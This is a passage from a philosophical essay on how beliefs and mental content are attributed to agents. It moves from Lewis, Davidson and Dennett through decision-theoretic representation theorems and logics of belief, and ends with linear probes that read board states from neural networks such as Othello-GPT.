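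But he would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that a constraint was still undiscovered. That makes his position hard to refute, since he would treat any counterexample as a reason to add a constraint. Adding one is more reasonable if it is something we already take for granted about people.

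### Davidson and Dennett

Davidson gave radical interpretation its name. According to Chalmers, Lewis starts from all the physical facts, while Davidson starts only from behaviour. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the evidence cannot include detailed knowledge of what a speaker believes or intends, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together.

Suppose Karl says "Ionlay!", an expression from one of Lewis's examples, whenever a lion appears. If we assume he is usually right about what is in front of him, we can conclude that the sentence is true when a lion is present. One evening he says it of a large dog. Either he has made a mistake or the sentence is also true of large dogs at dusk, and Davidson's interpreter chooses the explanation that fits better with everything else Karl says.

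Lewis thought that this problem, taken by itself, might have many solutions. In his view, Davidson paid too much attention to the beliefs people express in words and too little to the rest of their behaviour. Mary's walk to the refrigerator is evidence about her beliefs even if she says nothing. Davidson, by contrast, accepted that a creature without a language has no beliefs.

Dennett's version does not require language. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its surroundings and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. People who play against a chess computer do this when, knowing nothing about its program, they expect it to take an undefended queen because that would help it win. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in enough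 detail is a believer in the full sense. The behaviour has a real pattern that someone who followed only the movements of particles would miss.

Lewis thought that the best scheme should identify beliefs with physical states of the agent, whereas Dennett allowed that a belief might correspond to no particular state. They also differed over cases where two interpretations do equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes indeterminacy as the view that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Dennett accepted this view, and thought that if two interpretations predicted Mary's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would make one of them correct.

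### What a representation theorem proves

There is some mathematical support for the idea that behaviour can reveal beliefs. In decision theory, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each way the world might be. An agent's credence in something is her degree of belief in it, and her utilities measure how much she wants each consequence. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over the relevant possibilities E, of the probability p(E) multiplied by the utility u of what f would bring about if E were the case:

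EU(f) = Σ p(E) u(f(E))

A representation theorem starts from preferences alone. Suppose an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, for example that if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h, and that if two acts have the same consequences in some situation, her preference between them does not depend on what those consequences are. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that, given these and a few further axioms, there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that she prefers f to g exactly when f has greater expected utility than g, relative to p and u. The probability function is unique, provided that consequences have the same utility in every situation. The utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature.

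The theorem thus gives an interpretationist a way to get from preferences to beliefs. If we know enough about which acts Mary would choose over others, we can calculate how likely she thinks it is that there is juice in the refrigerator. But the theorem shows only that we can describe her as maximising expected utility, not that anything inside her corresponds to p.

Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two views of how p relates to an agent's preferences. Constructivists hold that the preferences are more basic and that p is just a convenient way to describe their pattern. Realists hold that credences are psychological states that help cause the preferences.

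### Zynda's example

Even if we grant that Mary has credences, her preferences do not show that they obey the laws of probability. Lyle Zynda made this point in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). Take the probability function p and define a belief function b:

b(E) = 9p(E) + 1

On this scale, certainty gets 10 and impossibility gets 1. If two possibilities exclude each other, the value of "one or the other" is the sum of their values minus 1. So b is not a probability function.

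Suppose Mary's probability that there is juice in the refrigerator is 0.9. Going to the refrigerator has utility 10 if there is juice and 0 if not. Going to the shop has utility 8.5 either way. The expected utilities are 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for the refrigerator and 8.5 for the shop, so she goes to the refrigerator.

With b, her degrees of belief are 9.1 for juice and 1.9 for no juice. We cannot put these numbers into the old formula, because which act came out better would depend on how we divided up the possibilities. The refrigerator would get 91. The shop's outcome is the same with or without juice, so we could count these as two possibilities, which would give the shop 9.1 × 8.5 + 1.9 × 8.5 = 93.5, or as one, which would give it 10 × 8.5 = 85.

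The example therefore needs a matching decision rule, which is to choose the act with the highest value of V:

V(f) = Σ [b(E) u(f(E)) − u(f(E))]

Now the refrigerator gets (9.1 − 1) × 10 + (1.9 − 1) × 0 = 81, and the shop gets (9.1 − 1) × 8.5 + (1.9 − 1) × 8.5 = 76.5. These are nine times the original expected utilities because b(E) − 1 = 9p(E), so V(f) = 9 EU(f) for every act. Multiplying every value by nine does not change which act has the highest value, so b with its rule fits exactly the same preferences as p with the usual rule.

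Alan Hájek took the two descriptions of Mary to be real rivals that attribute quite different beliefs to her, and asked why we should prefer the one that uses probabilities. Elliott replies that credences are states that numbers describe, and that the same states can have more than one numerical description. If we lay two rods end to end, the length of the whole in metres is the sum of the two lengths. If we instead recorded each length as nine times its value in metres plus one, we would have to subtract 1 from the sum to get the number for the whole, but the rods would be the same. Laws that mention length, such as the law for how far a spring stretches, would also look different on the new scale but would describe the same springs.

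I find this convincing. Each value of b corresponds to exactly one value of p, and the change in the decision rule just undoes the change of scale. But Elliott also describes a rival that he does not dismiss this way. Suppose Mary thinks that juice and no juice are equally likely, but values consequences differently in the two cases. She multiplies all her utilities by 1.8 if there is juice, and by 0.2 if there is none. Then the refrigerator gets 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 0 = 9, and the shop gets 0.5 × 15.3 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 8.5, as before.

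This interpretation uses real probabilities and fits the same preferences, but it ascribes a different belief. Savage's theorem excludes it only by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every situation. Without that assumption, an interpreter needs evidence other than Mary's choices to exclude it. If she saw a nearly full carton an hour ago, Lewis's principle of charity favours the interpretation on which she is confident that there is juice.

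### Believing in a bubble

An interpretation can fit all of an agent's acts and still be absurd. Williams develops an example that Lewis sketched in 1984. Karl sees a box of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, beyond his reach. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. On the ordinary interpretation, he believes that he lives in a world much like ours, wants to be rich in it, and thinks that hitting the seesaw will make him rich.

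On the rival interpretation, Karl believes that things behave in the usual ways only within a bubble a few hundred miles around him, and that the world beyond it is utterly different. He wants to be rich in a world like that. He is almost certain that a normal world does not exist, and he does not care whether he would be rich in one. He also thinks that hitting the seesaw will make him rich, so this interpretation explains what he does just as well.

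The trick works for other acts too. Pair each normal world w with a bubble world w* that matches it inside the bubble, and let the partner of w* be w. Then exchange Karl's attitudes to the partners:

p′(w) = p(w*) and u′(w) = u(w*)

Suppose that the value of an act is the average utility of the worlds in which Karl performs it, weighted by their probability given that he does. Partner worlds agree about everything Karl does and perceives, so the new probabilities and utilities give every act the same value as the old ones. This remains true when Karl gets new evidence, because evidence that rules out a world also rules out its partner. Asking Karl to bet on tomorrow's weather on another continent would not distinguish the new probabilities and utilities from the old ones either, since news of the result has to reach him inside the bubble.

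Savage's theorem does not rule out the rival, because it relies on preferences among far more acts than Karl could ever choose between. Williams found that Lewis's sketch succeeds on one leading theory of rational choice but fails on the one Lewis held, though Williams describes ways to extend the argument.

The permutation in this example changes the truth conditions of Karl's beliefs, whereas the swap of the key and the mug under in* left every truth condition unchanged. If Karl thinks that there are penguins in Antarctica, the rival interpretation replaces this with some belief about a world where the usual order stops long before Antarctica.

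The bubble is a serious problem for anyone who requires only that beliefs be consistent, respond coherently to evidence and make sense of what the agent does. It is less clearly a threat to Lewis's 1974 account. His principle of charity requires Karl to learn from evidence roughly as we do, and nobody we know concludes from ordinary evidence that the world stops behaving normally a few hundred miles away. Even so, Lewis gave this underdetermination as his reason for adding a preference for natural properties.

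### Williams's added constraints

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) combines interpretation with the theories of function. On his account, function fixes the contents of perception and of the intentions that control movement, much as it fixes what a fuel gauge represents.

Williams does not extend this account to belief. Sally may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and the wall may still fall down. Harry may want world peace and not get it. Nothing in either of them has malfunctioned, so her belief and his desire cannot simply have the functions of matching the world and changing it. Papineau and Millikan look for a more complicated function to cover such cases. Williams instead treats the contents of perception and intention as fixed, and then asks which interpretation of the states between them, including belief and desire, is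 correct.

His answer is that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational. Rationality, in his sense, requires good reasons for one's beliefs and actions as well as consistency. Karl's evidence does not support the belief that the world goes wrong beyond the bubble, so the ordinary interpretation makes Karl more rational and is therefore correct. Public language is explained last, by conventions that link sentences to thoughts whose content is already settled.

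This seems to rule out the bubble, but Williams takes facts about which beliefs evidence justifies as basic and does not explain them in physical terms. Fodor's condition C prohibited semantic and intentional words, and "justified" is perhaps neither, but someone who doubts that beliefs fit into the physical world may have the same doubt about facts about what people ought to believe. Adam Pautz, who is sympathetic to this approach for some basic beliefs and desires, raises several worries about Williams's version and proposes to modify it.

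The account is also limited because our theories of good reasoning are about people. Williams concedes that to interpret an alien mind, we would need either an account of alien rationality or a theory of rationality that assumes nothing about how a mind works, and that we have neither. An investigator who applied his account to an unfamiliar agent would have to guess what counts as a good reason for that agent.

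### Cummins on adding machines

Robert Cummins gives interpretation a more limited role. In *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), he argues that we should choose a scientific theory and ask what representation would have to be for that theory to be true and explanatory, rather than ask what mental representation is in general. He looks most closely at the theory that thinking is computation with symbols.

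His answer, which he called interpretational semantics, is easiest to see in a calculator. Pressing keys for two numerals and a plus sign causes a third numeral to appear. Let g be the function from the two numerals to the third, and let I be an interpretation that assigns a number to each numeral. The calculator adds, within the limits of its display, if for all numerals x and y:

I(g(x, y)) = I(x) + I(y)

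On Cummins's view, the numerals represent numbers because the machine's physical steps match addition in this way. The numerals don't need a particular kind of cause or a biological function. The interpretation explains how a device that only moves electrical charges can do arithmetic.

Other interpretations fit the same device. One of them, J, assigns to each numeral x the number 2^I(x). Since 2^(a + b) = 2^a × 2^b, J(g(x, y)) is equal to J(x) × J(y), so under J the calculator multiplies. Cummins accepted this kind of result. On his view, what a state represents is relative to the function we want to explain, so the display can represent a sum in one explanation and a product in another.

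Cummins could accept it because he separated representation from belief. He thought it a mistake to assume that the symbols in a computational theory have the same kind of content as ordinary beliefs and desires. The claim that beliefs inherit their content from internal symbols is a substantial theory, which he attributed mainly to Fodor. If Cummins is right, someone could know what every symbol in a machine represents, for the purpose of explaining its computations, and still not know whether the machine believes anything.

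### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan also separates what a computational theory needs from what we ordinarily say. Her main example is David Marr's theory of early vision. According to Marr, the visual system slightly blurs the pattern of light intensities on the retina, then calculates how sharply the intensity changes from place to place. In symbols, it computes ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the array of intensities, G is the blurring function, ∗ applies one to the other, and ∇² is a second derivative. Points where the result crosses zero tend to correspond to the edges of objects.

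Egan holds that the mathematical description is the essential part of the theory. It would be true of the same mechanism in any surroundings. In a world where shadows caused sudden changes in brightness, the mechanism would compute the same function, but we would say its states represented shadows rather than edges. She calls this everyday content a gloss. It shows how computing the function helps the creature see in its environment, but it is not part of the theory proper.

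A gloss depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. Someone interested in how frogs feed might say a frog's state represents food, while someone interested in the frog's eye might say the state represents something small, dark and moving. On Egan's view they need not be disagreeing, so there is no reason to look for a fact about selection that decides between them.

Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) defends this approach at length. She accepts that some internal states function as representations, but denies that calling them representations commits anyone to a special relation between mind and world, of the kind that Fodor and Dretske tried to describe in naturalistic terms. If she is right, the failure to find such a relation does not threaten cognitive science.

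### The realist's reply

Realists about content reply to interpretationists that the constraints on interpretation, not the act of interpreting, explain what an agent believes. Suppose the correct interpretation of Mary ascribes to her the belief about juice because she saw the carton and is now walking to the refrigerator. Then what she saw and what moves her to act help to explain the content of her belief, even if nobody ever interprets her. Lewis could agree, since his interpreter is only a device for presenting the problem. Realists disagree with him about whether the explanation has to start from whole persons and what it is rational for them to believe, or can start from the causes of single symbols.

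The dispute with Dennett and Davidson is more fundamental, because they give internal causes little weight. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, which its programmers filled in beforehand. Its remarks might be just like Mary's, and we could predict them just as well from the intentional stance. But no state of the machine combines with others to produce many different actions, as Mary's belief about the juice does. Most people conclude that the machine does not believe what it says. Dennett could answer that no such table could exist, since it would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. That is a fair point about real machines, but a realist can still say that Mary is a believer because of whatever she has in place of the table.

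A realist can object to Cummins and Egan that if a state represents edges only because a theorist finds it useful to describe it that way, the theorist's own thoughts about edges cannot get their content in the same way without the regress that Ryder noted. Egan's mathematical descriptions do not obviously avoid this problem, since the same calculator can be interpreted as adding or as multiplying.

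Egan can reply that she is describing what cognitive science needs, and that cognitive science does not need to explain how theorists have thoughts. This seems right, since a vision scientist can do without a final answer about edges and shadows. But the reply does not cover cases in which the question is whether an agent is mistaken. If the household robot has stored In(n1, n3) and the key is in the drawer, a theorist who glosses the sentence as about the key will say that the robot is wrong. Another theorist, who wants to explain how the robot's memory works, might gloss it as about the last place where the robot saw the key, and on that gloss the robot is right.

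## What turns a representation with content into a belief

Even if In(n1, n3) means that the key is in the chest, it does not follow that the robot believes this. The robot might have stored the sentence as an instruction, or as an assumption to try out while it compares plans.

### One sentence in three roles

Suppose the robot keeps three separate lists, and the sentence In(n1, n4), "the key is in the drawer", can appear on any of them. Its truth condition is the same each time, but its causes and effects differ:

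| | As a belief | As a goal | As a supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts it on the list | The robot sees the key in the drawer, or infers that it is there | The owner asks the robot to put the key away | The robot wants to work out what would follow |
| What the robot does on seeing the key on the floor | Deletes the sentence | Keeps the sentence and picks up the key | Can keep the sentence until it finishes planning |
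| What the robot infers | The drawer is not empty | It had better open the drawer | The drawer would not be empty in that case |
| What the robot does when it needs the key | Goes to the drawer | Looks wherever it believes the key is | Looks wherever it believes the key is |

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if a list doesn't match what is in the basket, the man should change the basket, whereas the detective should change his list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* reports that philosophers generally sort attitudes into a belief-like camp and a desire-like camp.

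Direction of fit separates beliefs from goals but is less helpful with suppositions. If the robot supposes that the key is in the drawer when the key is on the floor, the robot has no reason to change either the sentence or the world.

Even a thermostat has something like a belief and a goal. In an example from Chalmers, it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. Both states could be numbers in the same format. The 60 is the reading because the air in the room changes it, and the 70 is the target because the heating stays on until the reading matches it.

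### The belief box

The phrase "belief box", which comes from Stephen Schiffer, stands for a functional role that psychologists are supposed to describe in detail. Roughly, a Mentalese sentence has that role if:

- perception, other people's reports and inference tend to put it there;
- evidence against it tends to remove it;
- the agent uses it as a premise, together with its other beliefs, and accepts the conclusions outright;
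- it combines with desires to produce actions that would satisfy those desires if it were true.

A supposition can also be a premise, but the agent accepts its consequences only conditionally. If Mary supposes that there is no juice, she may conclude that she would have to go to the shop, but she doesn't go.

Experimenters can use the normal causes of belief to change a belief without changing the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research that separated smokers' beliefs about their cigarettes from whether the cigarettes contained nicotine. Gu and colleagues found in 2015 that believing one was getting nicotine affected cravings, and a kind of learning from rewards, more than actually getting it did. The result is hard to explain unless smokers have states that depend on what they are told and affect what they feel and learn.

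However, a state can play some parts of the role without playing the others. People with the Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Some do not look for the missing person or call the police, and arguments and evidence rarely change their minds. Philosophers disagree about whether these people believe what they say. If belief is a cluster of typical causes and effects, there may be no definite answer.

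In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor used functional role to explain what makes a state a belief, but he denied that it also determines what the belief is about. In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Dennett (1988) calls the result an "eviscerated functionalism" because he thinks content is what functional roles explain best. Fodor accepted that his view implies someone's entire mental life could consist of thinking that three is a prime number.

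Even if Fodor was right that a symbol can have its content regardless of the agent's other states, it is much harder to see how a belief could be the only state in a mind. A sentence that is alone in a mind can't combine with desires to produce an action, or with other beliefs to support a conclusion. So an investigator still has to look at the agent's other states to find out whether the agent believes anything.

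### Belief as truth in every compatible world

Logicians have mostly taken the belief role for granted and asked when a sentence of the form "the agent believes that p" is true. Tarski's clauses do not cover such sentences. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka proposed an answer in terms of possible worlds. His work is the basis of doxastic logic, the logic of belief.

For each world w, let R(w) be the set of worlds that are compatible with everything the agent believes in w. Write Bp for "the agent believes that p". Then:

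Bp is true in w if and only if p is true in every world in R(w).

Let k be the sentence "the key is in the chest" and m the sentence "the mug is in the drawer". If we ignore everything else, there are four worlds. Suppose the robot has seen the mug in the drawer and has no information about the key:

| World | k | m | Compatible with the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Yes |
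| 2 | True | False | No |
| 3 | False | True | Yes |
| 4 | False | False | No |

Since m is true in worlds 1 and 3, Bm is true. Bk is false because k is false in world 3, and B¬k is false because k is true in world 1, so the robot has no opinion about where the key is. But it believes "k or not k", which is true in both worlds. Under this definition, then, the robot can believe that one of two things is true without believing either one in particular.

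It also allows false beliefs. If somebody has put the mug on the table and the key is in the chest, the actual world is world 2, which the robot's beliefs exclude. For knowledge, Hintikka required the actual world to be among the compatible worlds, because nobody can know something false.

### Logical omniscience

Now suppose the owner tells the robot that the key is in the chest if the mug is in the drawer, and the robot believes her. This conditional is false in world 3, so only world 1 is still compatible with what the robot believes. Since k is true in world 1, the robot already believes that the key is in the chest, although we haven't said that it drew an inference.

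The same thing happens with any beliefs and anything that follows from them:

1. Suppose the agent believes A1, …, An, and these sentences together entail C.
2. By the definition of B, each of A1, …, An is true in every world in R(w).
3. Since they entail C, C is also true in every one of those worlds.
4. So, by the definition of B again, the agent believes C.

Logicians call this result logical omniscience. It implies that the agent believes every logical truth, because a logical truth is true in all worlds. It also implies that an agent with contradictory beliefs believes everything, because no world is compatible with a contradiction. R(w) is therefore empty, and any sentence is true in every member of an empty set.

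No real agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules do not know whether White can. A robot that stored both "if m then k" and m might need time to infer k, or might never infer it.

One response is to change what B means. Hintikka mentioned that his knowledge operator could be read as describing what follows from an agent's knowledge, not the knowledge itself, though he did not favour this reading. If B likewise describes what follows from an agent's beliefs, the proof raises no problem, but the logic no longer describes what the agent believes.

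Doxastic logic also leaves open how an investigator could find R(w), because Hintikka's definition takes R(w) as given, just as Tarski's clauses take denotation as given. We could define an operator for goals with a clause of exactly the same form, using the worlds in which the robot gets what it wants. The logic doesn't determine which set of worlds represents the robot's beliefs and which represents its goals.

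### Explicit and implicit belief

AI researchers were building programs that stored sentences and could draw only some of their consequences, so they had a practical reason to want a less demanding kind of belief. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, complained that nobody had adequately characterised the beliefs a "knowledge base" was supposed to contain. He separated an agent's explicit beliefs from its implicit beliefs, which include all the logical consequences of the explicit ones. Hintikka's definition works for implicit belief, so only explicit belief needs a new one.

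For explicit belief, Levesque replaced worlds with situations, which can be incomplete or even incoherent. A situation may support neither k nor ¬k, or it may support both. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation that its explicit beliefs leave open supports the truth of that sentence. This blocks the proof of omniscience in two ways:

- A situation that contains no information about the key does not support "k or not k". So the robot need not explicitly believe this, though it is a logical truth.
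- "If k then m" is equivalent to "not k or m". A situation that supports both k and ¬k therefore supports k and "if k then m", but it need not support m. So the robot can explicitly believe both premises without explicitly believing the conclusion.

To apply Levesque's logic, an investigator has to know which sentences the agent holds explicitly, but not how the agent reasons. That is convenient, but it means the logic assumes the same modest powers of reasoning for every agent. It also explains the robot's failure to infer m in an odd way. Even if the robot is just slow, the logic has to represent it as leaving open a situation in which the key both is and is not in the chest.

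### Konolige's deduction model

Konolige (1983) observed in *A Deductive Model of Belief* that a typical knowledge-based program has a store of sentences and a mechanism that draws inferences from them, usually not all the valid ones. He therefore modeled an agent as a pair ⟨Δ, ρ⟩, where Δ is a set of sentences and ρ is a set of inference rules. The agent believes whatever it can derive from Δ using the rules in ρ.

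Suppose Δ contains just m and "if m then k". If the robot's only rule lets it infer A from A ∧ B, it does not believe k, but if we add modus ponens, it believes k. An agent with a complete set of rules would believe everything that follows from Δ, so logical omniscience is a special case of Konolige's model.

In Konolige's model, beliefs depend on the forms of sentences, so an agent can believe A ∧ B without believing B ∧ A if it has no rule for deriving the second from the first. Hintikka's definition rules this out because the two sentences are true in the same worlds. Konolige's model is therefore closer to Fodor's picture, in which thinking consists of operations on the forms of internal sentences.

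To apply the model, an investigator must know every sentence in the agent's base set and every rule it uses. She can get these from the source code of a program built from such sentences and rules, but not from a brain. On this model, the agent already believes anything it could eventually derive, unless the rules set a limit. The model does not apply to an agent that stores what it knows as a map.

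### Fagin and Halpern's awareness

An agent can also fail to believe something because it lacks a concept. If the robot has no symbol for electrons, it can't believe that "the key is in the chest or electrons have mass". But Levesque's logic implies that the robot explicitly believes this if it explicitly believes that the key is in the chest (k), because any situation that supports k also supports "k or p", whatever p is.

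Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, introduced a logic in which, roughly, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The logic keeps Hintikka's definition for implicit belief and gives each agent, in each world, a set of sentences of which it is aware. Then:

The agent explicitly believes p if and only if it implicitly believes p and is aware of p.

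Being "aware" of a sentence can mean having all the concepts in it, or being able to work out its truth value within a certain time. On the second interpretation, the robot could explicitly believe m and "if m then k" but believe k only implicitly, because it has not had time to work k out.

This flexibility is useful, but it makes the logic less informative. The logic can represent any consistent collection of sentences about the key and the mug as an agent's explicit beliefs. We let the compatible worlds be those in which all the sentences are true, and let the agent be aware of exactly those sentences. So unless we say what awareness consists in, the awareness set is only a list of what the agent explicitly believes, and it explains as little as a list of valences. To use the logic to discover an agent's beliefs, we need independent evidence about which concepts the agent has or what it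 can compute.

Fagin and Halpern also described a logic for agents that don't combine all their beliefs. It treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. For example, the part of the robot that tidies rooms might use the sentence "the key is in the chest" while the part that answers questions uses "the key is in the drawer". The robot then believes each sentence without believing that the key is in both places. An investigator who found both sentences would have to know whether the robot ever uses them together to tell whether it believes their conjunction.

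### Information without stored sentences

In the mid-1980s, Stanley Rosenschein pointed out that a machine's states can carry information even if the machine stores no sentences. In his theory of situated automata, a machine state s carries the information that p if and only if p holds in every possible situation in which the machine is in s.

Suppose that a robot contains a single bit b and no sentences. Its designer arranges that:

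1. b is 0 when the robot is first switched on.
2. b becomes 1 only when the robot has just put the key in the chest and closed the lid.
3. b becomes 0 as soon as anyone opens the lid.

If the key can leave the chest only through the open lid, then the key is in the chest whenever b is 1. This conditional holds at the start because b is 0, and no later event can make it false. So when b is 1, the machine's state carries the information that the key is in the chest. If the robot's motors take it to the chest whenever it needs the key and b is 1, the robot can use this information without deriving anything.

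Rosenschein's definition has the same form as Hintikka's, but it also specifies which worlds are compatible with the machine's state, which doxastic logic does not do. They are all the worlds in which the machine is in that state, and they depend on how the machine is built and what its surroundings are like. If the key's being in the chest entails that the chest is not empty, b carries that information too. This is a form of omniscience, but it is harmless here because nobody claims that the machine has worked out the consequences. Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling used the theory to design machines that did not need to use logic themselves, and to prove what information the machines' states would carry.

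However, carrying information is not the same as believing. Suppose a thief can drill through the bottom of the chest and take out the key. Then b could be 1 while the key is gone, so b never carried the information that the key was in the chest. On this definition no state can carry false information, so if believing were carrying information, the robot could not have a false belief. We could count only normal situations, without drills, but then we would have to say which situations are normal, and Dretske and Fodor had trouble doing that. Also, b would carry the same information even if no wire connected it to the rest of the machine, and a bit that never affects what the robot does is not a belief.

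According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor argued in 1986 that a system can respond selectively to something like a crumpled shirt only if it can manipulate representations of crumpled shirts. No law of nature applies to things because they are crumpled shirts, so no simple detector could pick them out. Rosenschein could reply that a complicated circuit might. The dispute would then be about whether the circuit's intermediate states were representations.

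### The program that got its queen out early

In his 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett gives the example of a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early." An opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though the program stored no instruction to bring it out early.

To see how this can happen, suppose a simple chess program looks only one move ahead and scores each move by the number of squares its queen could go to next. It plays White, and each side has begun by moving the pawn in front of its king forward two squares. The queen can now move to four squares. From f3 it could move to fifteen, the most that any move allows, so the program brings its queen out on the second move. The program has represented the board, some possible moves and their scores, but it has not represented the advice to bring the queen out early.

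Levesque's distinction between explicit and implicit belief does not help here. Your belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter was plausibly implicit, because it followed from other things you believed about elephants and Jupiter. But "I should get my queen out early" describes what the program tends to do with its sentences about where the pieces are, and does not follow from those sentences.

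Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation." The chess program never uses a stated rule about its queen, so Fodor did not expect it to contain one.

He had good reason not to require that agents represent every rule they follow, because some rules have to be built into the way a system works. In 1895 Lewis Carroll described a reasoner who writes down each rule of inference as a further premise before using it. The reasoner then needs another rule to get from the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion, and so never reaches it.

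The difference matters to anyone who wants to change how a program plays. A second program might read the sentence "Bring the queen out early" from a file of advice before choosing a move. A programmer can stop it from bringing the queen out early by deleting that sentence, but to break the first program's habit she has to change its scoring, which may affect its play for the rest of the game. The second program could also use the sentence for other purposes, such as explaining its move to a spectator. Fodor can say that only the second program has an internal state with the content ascribed in the remark.

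Dennett could accept all this and still say that both programs think they should get their queens out early, since from the intentional stance the remark predicts their play equally well. He also saw no reason to expect ordinary talk about people's beliefs to correspond to their inner workings any more directly than the remark about the queen did. Fodor's reply shows that his theory can accommodate examples like the chess program, provided that enough human beliefs are unlike them, but it does not show that ordinary talk about beliefs has this more direct correspondence.

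## Interpreting the internal states of neural networks

A chess programmer decides where in memory to store the position of the queen. Nobody makes such decisions for a neural network, which starts with random settings that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. The trained network converts an input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and converts that list into another, layer by layer, until it reaches an output. If some of those numbers stand for a key or a chest, no designer assigned them that meaning. But investigators can record every activation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

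### Probes as interpretations

A probe is a classifier that an investigator trains to read a stated feature or proposition off a network's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

The probe classifies p as true if w1h1 + w2h2 + … + wnhn + b > 0, and as false otherwise.

To train a probe, the investigator chooses a proposition p, collects inputs for which she knows whether p is true, and adjusts the probe's weights until it classifies as many of those inputs correctly as possible. The probe maps activations to a truth value, so it is a proposed interpretation of the network's states. Unlike Tarski's clauses, it starts with a whole proposition and doesn't pair any part of the network with a name or a predicate.

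Li and colleagues, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), tried this with language models, networks that predict text. In one of their small worlds, Alchemy, the text gave the initial contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then a series of actions. The other, TextWorld, was a text-based game with a fixed layout of rooms and changing arrangements of objects. The probes had to recover facts about each beaker or object from the activations, and an object counted as correct only if the probe got every proposition about it right. The researchers could recover the state of individual objects from both language models. This seemed to result mainly from the models' earlier training on ordinary text, not from training on the small worlds.

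*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that adding descriptions of the true state to the Alchemy training data significantly improved predictions of both the state and the text, compared with training on text alone.

In 2023 another group, Li, Hopkins and colleagues, used a simpler world, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move traps a line of the opponent's discs and changes their colour. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that the network, Othello-GPT, has about 25 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of moves, not the board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. The 2023 study found that probes could read the state of the board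 from the network's activations, but only if the probes were nonlinear.

### What later work revised

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well one could predict the board without tracking which discs had changed colour. A classifier given the player who placed each disc, but no information about colour changes, was right about 80% of the time. The linear probe for black, white or empty was right only 74% of the time, so its successes are no evidence that the network tracks the changes.

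To compare scores, Garg measures how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the best possible score a probe closes:

U = (probe score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The moves determine the board, so the best possible score is 1. For the linear probe, U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3. A non-linear probe closed 45% of the gap between 0.80 and 1.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it worked much better to ask whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In Garg's recheck, a linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and perfect accuracy.

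Why should this matter, when anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white"? Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is. The disc is black if and only if m = t. Now suppose that a linear probe could compute this from m and t, so that αm + βt + c is positive exactly when m = t:

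1. If m and t are both 0, c > 0. If both are 1, α + β + c > 0. Adding these gives α + β + 2c > 0.
2. If only m is 1, α + c ≤ 0. If only t is 1, β + c ≤ 0. Adding these gives α + β + 2c ≤ 0.

The two results contradict each other, so no linear probe can do it. "Mine" can therefore be easy to read from a network's activations and "black" hard to read, even though the activations contain enough information for both.

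This resembles the choice between "in" and in*, which Lewis would have settled by choosing the relation closer to fundamental physics. Another standard, suggested by the Othello probes, is to prefer the description that a simpler probe can read off the system's own states. But this assumes that simplicity for the probe reflects something about the network.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models. They reported accuracies of up to 99% without labelled examples and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

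### Which square does a move stand for?

Othello-GPT receives each move as an arbitrary symbol, so interpreting the probe's output as a disc on c4 requires knowing which symbol stands for which square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this convention, together with the rule that turns a sequence of moves into a board, a "bridge principle", which the investigator supplies.

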